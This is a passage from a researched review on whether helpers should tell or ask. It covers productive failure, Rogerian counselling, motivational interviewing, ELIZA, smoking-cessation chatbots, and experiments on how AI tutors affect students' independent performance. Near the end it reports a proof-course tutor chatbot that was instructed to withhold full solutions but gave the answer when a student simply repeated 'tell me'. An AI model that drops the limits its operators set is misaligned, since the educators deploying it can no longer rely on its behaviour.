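Some supporters of problem-based learning, including Schmidt, Loyens and colleagues (2007) in *Problem-based learning is compatible with human cognitive architecture*, agreed that beginners need guidance but replied that their methods provide plenty of it. Kapur's reply is different, because his students get no guidance on the content at first. He accepts that pure discovery teaches little, but points out that this doesn't make direct instruction the best method, or make a failed attempt useless when an explanation follows. He also argues that students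 are rarely complete beginners. Ninth-graders know about averages and graphs, and have some idea of what "consistent" means, so a well-chosen problem lets them draw on long-term memory, where the limits of working memory don't apply.

### When explanation first did better

Both sides now agree that students must get an explanation at some point, but they disagree about whether it should come before or after students try the problems. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, tested the order in two randomised experiments with Australian children aged about 10. The children used figures for electrical energy used and light given out to work out which light bulb was the most efficient. Half spent 15 minutes on these problems before a 25-minute lesson, and the other half spent 15 minutes on them afterwards. All the children attended the lesson together,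 and each group read about an unrelated topic while the other solved problems.

| Test | Problem first | Explanation first | Advantage of explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (64 children), similar questions, out of 35 | 17.6 | 24.7 | 0.56 SD |
| Experiment 1, transfer questions, out of 28 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 0.47 SD (could be chance) |
| Experiment 2 (71 children), similar questions, out of 48 | 21.4 | 31.1 | 0.57 SD |
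| Experiment 2, transfer questions, out of 27 | 10.2 | 15.2 | 0.56 SD |

The children took these tests six days after the lesson in the first experiment and one day after in the second, which also used problems with an extra step. Ashman and colleagues explain the results by "element interactivity", the number of things a student must keep in mind at once, which they count as eight in the first experiment and twelve in the second. They argue that explanation should come first when this number is high, and that trying the problems first may help when it is low.

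Supporters of productive failure can explain the same results differently. The children were in the age group for which trying first doesn't usually help, and they worked for only 15 minutes. The lesson dealt with a common mistake but was not built from their own solutions. But Ashman and colleagues make a fair complaint about Kapur's 2014 experiments. To keep the groups comparable, students who had just learned the standard method had to spend a long time solving a single problem in different ways, which few teachers would ask of them.

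Element interactivity is hard to use as a guide because it depends on what the student already knows as well as on the material. It also failed to predict the result in Chen, Woolcott and Kalyuga's *Comparing alternative sequences of examples and problem-solving tasks*, where the order of examples and problem-solving tasks made no difference to conceptual knowledge, whether element interactivity was low or high.

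Moving the explanation after the problem solving is not enough by itself. In Loibl, Tillema and colleagues' *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (2020), students who got the explanation first were better at procedures, and those who got it later did not understand the concepts any better.

### A late answer is still an answer

Kapur expects teachers to give students the solution after they have struggled. In an interview with Terada for the education website Edutopia, he says, "We don't want students to flounder", and explains that failure can make students aware of a gap in their knowledge and keen to fill it, but a teacher still has to put the new knowledge together for them. His experiments therefore support delaying answers, but they don't support an assistant that never gives them.

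Kapur and Roll advise teachers to let students struggle before teaching them for three to five big ideas a semester, not in every lesson. A student who only needs to get quicker at solving equations would gain nothing from this method. It also requires someone who knows the standard solution, so it would do little to help a person deciding whether to take a job in another city.

Chatbots make it easy for students to get a solution before trying the problem themselves. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a study of ways to make students aware of how they use AI, includes an exercise that deliberately has them do this. Students receive a problem, immediately ask the AI for a complete solution, copy it, and after a distraction try a similar problem alone. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes asking an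 AI before making any attempt as a route to "unproductive success", and suggests that the timing of access may decide whether AI helps or harms learning. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, advises students to "construct before you delegate", but adds that this doesn't mean making work as hard as possible and that feedback must follow the struggle.

A developer could easily make a chatbot wait for an attempt before it answers. To copy Kapur's method, though, the chatbot would also have to choose a problem that the student can partly solve, hold back its hints, and then use the student's own solution to explain the standard one. If it gave the same explanation whatever the student had tried, it would only be delaying the answer.

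## Client-centred counselling and the programs that imitate it

Clients mostly bring counsellors problems about how to live, which usually have no standard solution. In the 1940s the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that counsellors should stop trying to provide solutions. His client-centred therapy, which he first called non-directive, is the best-known method of helping people without telling them what to do, and programmers have imitated it since the 1960s.

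### Why Rogers gave no advice

Rogers set out the method in *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942). Arnold (2014), in *Behind the Mirror*, a close reading of his work, lists his objections to directing clients. People who get advice may come to depend on the counsellor to solve their problems. A counsellor who sets the goals may keep clients from working out their own, and one who picks the topics may keep them from saying what is on their minds. Rogers also feared that counsellors would talk clients into things with their "persuasive powers". Even a correct insight could do harm, because clients may become defensive when they hear it from someone else. He therefore told counsellors who noticed a pattern in a client's life to keep it to themselves.

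This restraint makes sense only if clients can manage without the insight. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, claimed that they can, and that they know which concerns they are ready to explore, how often they should come, and when they have finished. Other therapists also said they believed in their clients' strength, but Rogers compared them to a mother who trusts her adolescent son to run his own life as long as he takes "the directions of which she approves". Forty years later, his central hypothesis in *Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1986) was still that people have "vast resources for self-understanding" and for directing themselves, which they can use in the right psychological climate.

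In Rogers's approach, the counsellor gave no advice and also avoided questioning, probing, interpretation, persuasion and even reassurance. The counsellor's main tool was the reflective statement, which restates what the client has said or felt. In a 1946 book for people counselling returned soldiers, Rogers and his student Jonathan Wallen allowed only one other technique, accepting a remark with something like "I see". Arnold describes a session from that book in which a man says that his family never expressed emotion, and that this has caused trouble with his wife ever since they married. The counsellor asks how long he has been married. Rogers and Wallen considered this a mistake because the question passed over the man's feelings and interrupted him.

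Suppose the person with the job offer tells a counsellor, "The money's much better, but everyone I know is here." An adviser might say, "Take it, you can always visit." Someone who prefers asking questions might say, "What would you miss most?" A counsellor following Rogers would say, "You'd like the money, but you don't want to lose your friends." The client might think about this and say, "I don't think I'd lose them. I'm afraid they wouldn't notice I'd gone."

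The question would probably have led the client to list things they missed. The reflective statement left the client free to say something else, and because it was slightly wrong, it also gave them something to correct. According to Arnold, Rogers warned counsellors not to speak as authorities on a client's feelings, and he eventually treated reflective statements as tentative guesses for the client to amend. He also came to think that technique mattered less than whether the counsellor really accepted and understood the client.

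The method was hard on clients who wanted advice. Rogers quotes a young trainee minister whose clients kept asking for a hint. The minister wondered whether it was right "to leave a person helpless" when he could show them the way out. He decided it depended on whether he truly believed that people can work out their own lives. His answer addressed what clients were capable of, but not what they had asked for. Rogers let clients choose the goals, topics and pace, but not whether to hear the counsellor's opinion.

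Rogers said in 1946 that if counsellors followed his principles, "the great majority" of clients would gain insight and choose better goals. His main evidence was William Snyder's analysis of a number of cases, in which clients first released their feelings, then gained insight, then made more positive choices. An analysis like this can't show whether the clients would have done as well with advice, or with no counsellor at all.

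### Was Rogers neutral?

Rogers was one of the first therapists to record sessions for research, so others could check how non-directive he was. By 1946 he himself saw traces of "subtle directiveness" in his earlier published cases, including the one in his 1942 book. A psychology textbook from Macmillan prints part of a later session in which a weeping client insists on not caring about someone's bad opinion. Rogers answers that "some part of you cares because some part of you weeps over it". The reply is perceptive, but it is an interpretation that contradicts what the client had just said.

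Charles Truax, a former colleague of Rogers, tested the matter more systematically in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966). He drew 40 short excerpts from recordings of one long, successful case. Each contained a remark by Rogers, the client's answer and Rogers's next remark. Clinical psychologists rated how empathic, accepting and directive Rogers was, and rated the client's answers on nine qualities, such as insight and anxiety. If Rogers accepted everything equally, his manner should not have depended on what the client had just said.

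Rogers's responses varied with five of the nine qualities. He responded more favourably, for example, when the client showed insight or spoke in a style similar to his own. Four of those five qualities also changed during the therapy in the direction Rogers had favoured. Truax concluded that Rogers, apparently without meaning to, had been reinforcing some kinds of talk, much as a psychologist rewards an animal for certain behaviour.

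One case cannot prove that the rewards caused the changes. A client who is getting better may show more insight whatever the therapist does, and it is easier to respond with empathy to a clear statement than to a muddled one. But the result counts against the claim of neutrality, because that claim was about how Rogers behaved, and he did not treat all statements alike. Someone who never gives advice can still steer a conversation by sounding more interested in some answers than in others. Clients may find this harder to notice than a leading question, because the therapist never puts an opinion into words.

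### Motivational interviewing

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor wants the client to make a particular change, such as drinking less or stopping smoking, and tries to get the client to supply the reasons. The method does not claim to be neutral. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* traces it to Rogers but calls it "strategically goal-directed". William Miller first described it in 1983 as a way of counselling people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It usually takes one to four sessions.

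Motivational interviewing is meant for people who are ambivalent about change. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes but knows they are harmful already has arguments for both sides. Miller and Rollnick call the helper's urge to correct such a person the "righting reflex". If the counsellor says that smoking is deadly, the smoker is likely to defend it, perhaps by mentioning a grandfather who smoked until he was 90. The smoker then spends the session practising arguments for continuing to smoke.

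A counsellor who resists the urge asks open questions, makes reflective statements and praises the client's efforts. The counsellor may still inform or advise, but NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in an American register of treatment programmes, lists "asking permission before providing information or advice" among the techniques. This partly solves the young minister's problem, because a client who wants information can have it.

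The counsellor listens for "change talk", statements in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", statements in favour of carrying on. Suppose a smoker says, "I know I should stop, but it's the only break I get." Rogers would have tried to reflect both parts of the statement. A motivational interviewer might say, "You've been thinking about stopping", and leave out the part about the break. Truax found Rogers doing something close to this, but the interviewer does it on purpose.

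Researchers judge the quality of a motivational interviewing session partly by the ratio of the counsellor's reflective statements to questions. The usual recommendation is one to two reflective statements per question. An assistant that replies to everything with a question does badly by this standard.

The method gives clients more say than a lecture would, since they supply the reasons and make the decision, but they don't choose which way the counsellor steers them. This is a minor worry with smoking, because most smokers who seek counselling would like to stop. It is a bigger worry with the job offer, because a counsellor who draws out only the reasons for going, or only the reasons for staying, could lead the client to a decision that feels like their own.

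### Does it work?

Motivational interviewing began with a finding that Miller did not expect. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* recounts how he trained nine counsellors for a trial of behaviour therapy with problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The correlation between empathy and how clients were doing six months later was 0.82. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure can predict from the other:

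0.82² ≈ 0.67.

Empathy therefore predicted about two thirds of the variation in how much the clients drank, although all the counsellors were supposed to deliver the same treatment. There were only nine counsellors, so the true figure could be much lower.

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) then tested counselling style directly in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups got a two-session check-up immediately, one with a confrontational counsellor and the other with a client-centred one, while the third waited. Overall, the check-up reduced drinking by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. Clients who got it immediately did better than those who waited.

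The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Clients resisted the confrontational counsellors more, though, and those who resisted more were doing worse a year later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking after a year (a correlation of 0.65). Confrontation may be harmful, as people often conclude from this correlation, but counsellors probably also confront the clients who are most determined to keep drinking. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no difference between the styles, although with about 14 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

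A 2023 Cochrane review by Schwenker and colleagues combined the results of 93 studies of motivational interviewing for alcohol and drug use. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the review as finding that the method did better than no intervention and better than only giving people feedback. Schwenker and colleagues found little or no difference, however, between motivational interviewing and usual treatment or another active treatment. So motivational interviewing seems to help people somewhat, but there is little evidence that drawing out their reasons works better than other kinds of treatment, many of which involve more telling.

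Clients may still prefer this style of counselling, and achieving equal results with less pressure is a point in its favour. But that argument rests on respect for the client, and the trials mostly measured drinking and drug use.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that he chose this kind of conversation because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. This assumption hid ELIZA's lack of knowledge about boats.

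The program worked by finding keywords and rearranging the sentences that contained them. Suppose a user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA reads from left to right and swaps the pronouns, which gives "I are very helpful". It also recognises "you" as a keyword, so it tries the patterns stored under that word. The first pattern needs the words "I remind you of", and fails. The second needs "I are", and matches. ELIZA then takes whatever follows, "very helpful", and adds it to a stock phrase:

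"What makes you think I am" + "very helpful".

The next time the same pattern matches, ELIZA uses a different stock phrase to avoid repeating itself too soon. Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so ELIZA can reply, "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it may reply "Please go on" or return to something the user said earlier about "my" boyfriend or "my" mother. At the end of Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types only "Bullies". ELIZA's reply sounds insightful because it asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come, but the program is only reusing a sentence it had saved.

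In the published script, if someone types "I want to take the job", the first rule that fits produces "What would it mean to you if you got to take the job", a good question that a career counsellor might ask. If they type "Should I take the job", the first reply is "You say should you take the job", which only repeats the question.

ELIZA did not imitate a Rogerian counsellor very well. In the sample conversation, 11 of its 15 replies are questions and only two just restate what the woman said, or about 0.2 restatements per question. More importantly, a counsellor offers a reflective statement so that the client can correct any misunderstanding, whereas Weizenbaum says that one of the main objectives of ELIZA had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought that a better program would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them.

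Some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. A Seton Hill University page retells a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, who was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of her conversations with it. Weizenbaum had already warned in the 1966 paper that ELIZA showed how easy it is to create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps an illusion of judgement that deserves to be believed. He added, "A certain danger lurks there." People were starting to base important decisions on computer output, and he thought they needed to know when to believe it. In his view, a listener showed understanding by drawing valid conclusions from what it heard, not by keeping the conversation going.

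A program that only asks questions never has to show that it has understood the user. Someone who gets bad advice may spot the mistake, but a question such as "What would it mean to you?" fits almost any situation.

### Motivational-interviewing chatbots

Large language models can respond to what a person says, and researchers have begun to use them for motivational interviewing. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, built the chatbot MIBot by writing a long set of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians who practise motivational interviewing read trial conversations and suggested improvements. The early versions talked too much, assumed how much the person smoked, and began planning how to quit before the person had decided to.

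The researchers then paid 106 smokers to talk to the chatbot. The conversations typically lasted about 19 minutes. The smokers rated three things from 0 to 10 before the conversation, straight after it and a week later.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

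The smokers' confidence rose by 1.7 points over the week. Ali and colleagues had chosen confidence as their main measure because it predicts quitting best. Importance rose slightly, and the change in readiness could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the smokers became more confident, and roughly 14% became less so.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the increase was due to the chatbot. The researchers mostly selected people with low confidence, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. Paid participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Even if the chatbot raised their confidence, a leaflet might have done the same.

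The study is better evidence that a language model can follow the method. Ali and colleagues checked on a sample that GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those of human raters, then used it to label every statement in the transcripts. They compared the results with a public collection of human counselling demonstrations.

| Measure | MIBot | Good human demonstrations | Poor human demonstrations |
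|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's statements that fit the method | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflective statements per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

The smokers rated MIBot's empathy at 42 out of 50, compared with an average of 46 for nurses in another study. They gave it low marks for showing interest in them as whole people and for helping them make a plan. So a chatbot can follow the rules more consistently than human counsellors and still seem less understanding.

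A trial with a comparison group had less encouraging results. He, Basar and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned smokers to one of two chatbots that chose from replies written by people. One used motivational interviewing. For example, if a smoker worried about stained teeth, it might say that the smoker wanted to look and smell good and could see that smoking might affect that. The other gave unsolicited facts and advice, and challenged excuses such as "I only smoke in social situations". The 229 smokers who finished gave these ratings at the end.

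| Average rating | Motivational | Confrontational | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit (0 to 10) | 6.26 | 5.91 | 0.12 SD |
| Belief that they could resist smoking (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 2.82 | −0.09 SD |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.14 | 0.35 SD |
| Chatbot's empathy (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.94 | 0.64 SD |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.41 | 0.56 SD |

People clearly liked the motivational chatbot better, but by the end its users were hardly more inclined to quit than those who had used the confrontational one. Intention to quit did rise more between the first and second sessions with the motivational chatbot, by about 0.6 points against 0.2, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, who smoked about five cigarettes a day and were not very dependent on nicotine. The confrontation was also mild, and some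 of those who got the confrontational chatbot called it friendly and understanding in later interviews.

The interviews give some support for providing information. Almost all of the 16 people interviewed said that new facts, such as how many people their age smoke, had motivated them, and many wanted more. Those who had used the motivational chatbot were more likely to praise it for making them think about themselves. One said that being asked how it had felt to stop smoking was a useful reminder that it had felt good.

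*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing. Thirteen reported that the systems were practical or that users accepted them, but only three were randomised trials and only three studies reported substantial changes in behaviour. The University of California, San Francisco, began a larger randomised trial of a chatbot in September 2025, with a planned 440 smokers, according to its *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* says that participants will have access to the chatbot for six months, and that those who still smoke will get up to two text messages a week inviting them back to it. The programme also teaches people about quitting, so even if it works, the trial may not show how much of the benefit came from drawing out their own reasons to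 quit.

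## What people can do after the AI is taken away

Students who practise with a chatbot usually sit their exams without one, so schools are a convenient place to measure how well people perform on their own. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that gave answers with one that gave hints, in a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey.

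### The Turkish maths experiment

The students, in grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised alone, and then they took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

Classes differed only in the help they had during practice. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, either a plain chat called "GPT Base" or a more restricted version called "GPT Tutor".

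The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes sample prompts for GPT Base and GPT Tutor. GPT Base's prompt told it to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so anyone who typed "What is the answer?" usually got one. GPT Tutor's prompt told it to ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and to give no help until it knew. It could then explain a mistake or offer a hint, starting with as little information as possible. It could even supply the next step, but never the full solution.

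GPT Tutor's prompt also included teachers' notes on each problem. One problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes gave the solution: the first line has a slope of 2/3, so the parallel line does too, and its equation is

y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

The notes instructed GPT Tutor to ask students who hadn't started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student said the slope was 2, the tutor had to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. So GPT Tutor told students some things, but usually after they had shown some work.

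| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The 17% drop for GPT Base amounts to about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the control group, and students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

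GPT Base's users seem to have copied its answers without studying them. Their most common message was a request for the answer, although it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered their practice scores. If students had learned its faulty reasoning, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Students also accepted arithmetic errors, which they could have caught, about as readily as logical errors.

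Only GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so the two chatbots differed in more than whether they gave answers. On problems that GPT Base could reliably solve, practice scores rose by about as much for its users as for GPT Tutor's. Much of GPT Tutor's lead in practice scores therefore probably came from its greater accuracy.

GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base did on the exam, but its users scored no higher than the control group, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. The margin of error runs from about 0.11 SD worse to 0.08 SD better, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Perhaps the hints got students through each problem without teaching them the method. Or perhaps the control students learned something from getting stuck, even though they scored only 28 out of 100 in practice. These results give a school whose students already use a plain chatbot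 a good reason to replace it with something like GPT Tutor, but they don't give a school without a chatbot a reason to buy one. Bastani and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of similar shortcomings in Khanmigo, another tutor built on GPT-4.

### Solving less and skipping more

Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) prevented wrong answers by giving their assistant, GPT-5, the solutions in advance. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

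In the first experiment, people tried 15 fraction problems, some as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group could use the assistant on the first 12 problems and get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

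The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from SAT practice material. The table shows how people did on the final three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Difference | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% | 11% |
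| 2. Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and an attention test removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept some weak solvers like those dropped from the control group.

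In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the researchers dropped those who got all three of its easy problems wrong. This time the two groups lost similar shares of participants (12% and 13%). The control group also got a sidebar of solutions they had already seen. It disappeared when the other group lost the assistant, in case a sudden change of screen put people off. With these fixes, the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

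The second experiment is the better guide for fractions. It supports a modest loss of independent performance after about 15 minutes, but not much loss of persistence. The reading experiment had similar safeguards and gives stronger evidence of lost persistence, although the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether either effect would last until the next day.

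### Hints and answers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had used the assistant. Most had mainly taken answers.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

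People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for hints protects their skills. Those who ignored the assistant worked without AI, just as the control group did, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to teach anyone more than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The easy opening test did not reveal this difference, since all four groups scored about the same on it. A similar hidden difference could explain why the people who asked for hints did better than those who took answers. The people who asked for hints also only matched the control group, much as GPT Tutor's users did in Turkey.

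Other researchers have found the same association. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an assistant that would give the best move on request. People who explained their thinking to the assistant later did better alone on similar puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for solutions did worse (−0.22). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. People who find a puzzle hard have more reason to ask for the answer, so these comparisons don't show that asking caused the worse performance.

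### When an ordinary chatbot helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT, which did not stop them from taking answers. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and the rest could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and returned a week later for another test and essay they had not expected.

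| Test without AI | Control | Gain from access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 56.3% correct | 7.2 points (0.28 SD) |
| One week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 points (0.21 SD) |

Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, for instance by looking things up, which complicates the first result. Leaving out the rule-breakers gives an effect between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on whether proctors' reports, students' confessions or both are used to identify them. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but its result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The second essays, also written without AI, show a similarly uncertain gain of 0.24 SD.

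So the case for lasting learning is decent but not conclusive. The results are far from the harm seen in Turkey, and they fit the wider research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments that gave students AI tools and then tested them without any, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. They left out studies of people recruited from the general public, such as the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

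Another large experiment found no harm among adults. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentinians to diagnose a business problem and write an email to their boss about it, with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant did far better on the email. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions about the case. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't. More educated participants scored about the same either way. The questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the result shows that people had taken in some of what they wrote, but not that they could handle a new problem.

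### Task, time and delegation

The results conflict partly because the tests measured different things. The fraction problems tested whether people could carry out a procedure, and the assistant could carry it out for them during practice. People who let it do so missed the practice. The Middlebury tests covered facts and mechanisms, and in the chat logs, the most common use of ChatGPT was to explain concepts. A student who asks how CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place and reads the reply is studying for the test.

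That student has learned from being told. Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that explaining an idea and giving the finished answer to an exercise can have very different effects, although both count as telling. The results therefore don't support replacing explanations with questions.

The participants also had different reasons to make an effort. The Middlebury students knew that their main task was to learn, and correct test answers earned them tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes. Liu and colleagues' participants got a flat fee, and nobody warned them that the assistant would disappear, so taking the answers was a sensible way to finish. If they didn't want to practise fractions, an assistant that insisted on giving hints could at best have improved their skills by ignoring what they wanted.

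Contractor and Reyes also held study time nearly constant. Students in both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and those with AI used a little less of that time for writing and a little more for reading and searching. At home, students can use AI to finish early instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on inside the program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change.

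In supervised tests, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so for a student who used to get 60% right, the calculation is:

odds before = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

odds after = 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

share correct after = 1.125 ÷ 2.125 ≈ 53%.

Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't tell who had used AI, and the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. But in unsupervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer rose sharply over the same period. A change in the curriculum or the students' ability would not easily explain why scores rose in one setting and fell in the other.

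Fixed time is not enough to protect learning, because the Turkish sessions also had a fixed length. How students use the time matters too. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to class 61% of AI users as working with the chatbot, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Students who had it do the work initially scored 1.5 SD above the control group on their essays, but slightly below it a week later, when they had to write alone. However, there were only seven of these students, and they had chosen to use the chatbot this way.

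Better evidence on delegation comes from experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered some people away from simply taking its output. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, which used methods such as tutoring prompts, written guidance and a requirement to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four was the Turkish experiment, in which GPT Tutor's users scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than GPT Base's users. In one of the two exceptions, Bassner and colleagues found that learners with a hint-giving programming tutor gained about as much knowledge as those with plain ChatGPT. Steering people away from finished answers also differs from asking questions instead of explaining, which researchers have tested directly with tutors built into lessons.

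### Getting past the questions

A prompt that tells a chatbot to ask questions doesn't guarantee that students will answer them. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers gave them two AI tools. One was a chatbot instructed to ask Socratic questions, give partial hints and avoid complete proof steps. The other commented on a proof only after students submitted a written attempt.

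A randomly chosen half of the students got both tools earlier than the rest. While only they had access, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher, but they did no better on the next exam, which they took without AI. Their exam scores were about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

Some students got the chatbot to do their thinking just by asking again instead of working on the problem. In one conversation, the chatbot replied to a divisibility problem with guiding questions and a suggested substitution. The student wrote, "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot carried out the substitution. When the student wrote, "Tell me the answer", it gave the factorisation too, but still asked why this proved the result. This is answer leakage, in which a tutor discloses the solution before the learner has worked it out. Cordillera's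 students had a slower way to get an answer, which was to be wrong twice.

Another student did share an attempt, and the chatbot misread it. The problem was to count the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. There are 6 ways to choose the jacks. The student then chose three different ranks for the other cards and a suit for each:

6 × 220 × 4³ = 84,480.

This leaves out hands in which some of the other cards share a rank, such as two kings and a five. The correct method chooses any three of the 48 cards that aren't jacks:

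6 × 17,296 = 103,776.

The chatbot began well by asking whether the method might create duplicates or omissions. The student replied, "I am not sure", which is the kind of admission a Socratic tutor wants, but the chatbot then wrongly explained that the method counted some hands too often.

Once everyone had access, students scored about 3 points lower on the next exam for every 100 messages they sent the chatbot, even after adjustment for their previous exam and their confidence. Use of the tool that required an attempt showed no such link. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, but their evidence does not fully support this. Students may send more messages because they are struggling, and the randomised part of the study cannot separate the effects of the two tools, since students received both at once.

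## Khanmigo in Tennessee schools

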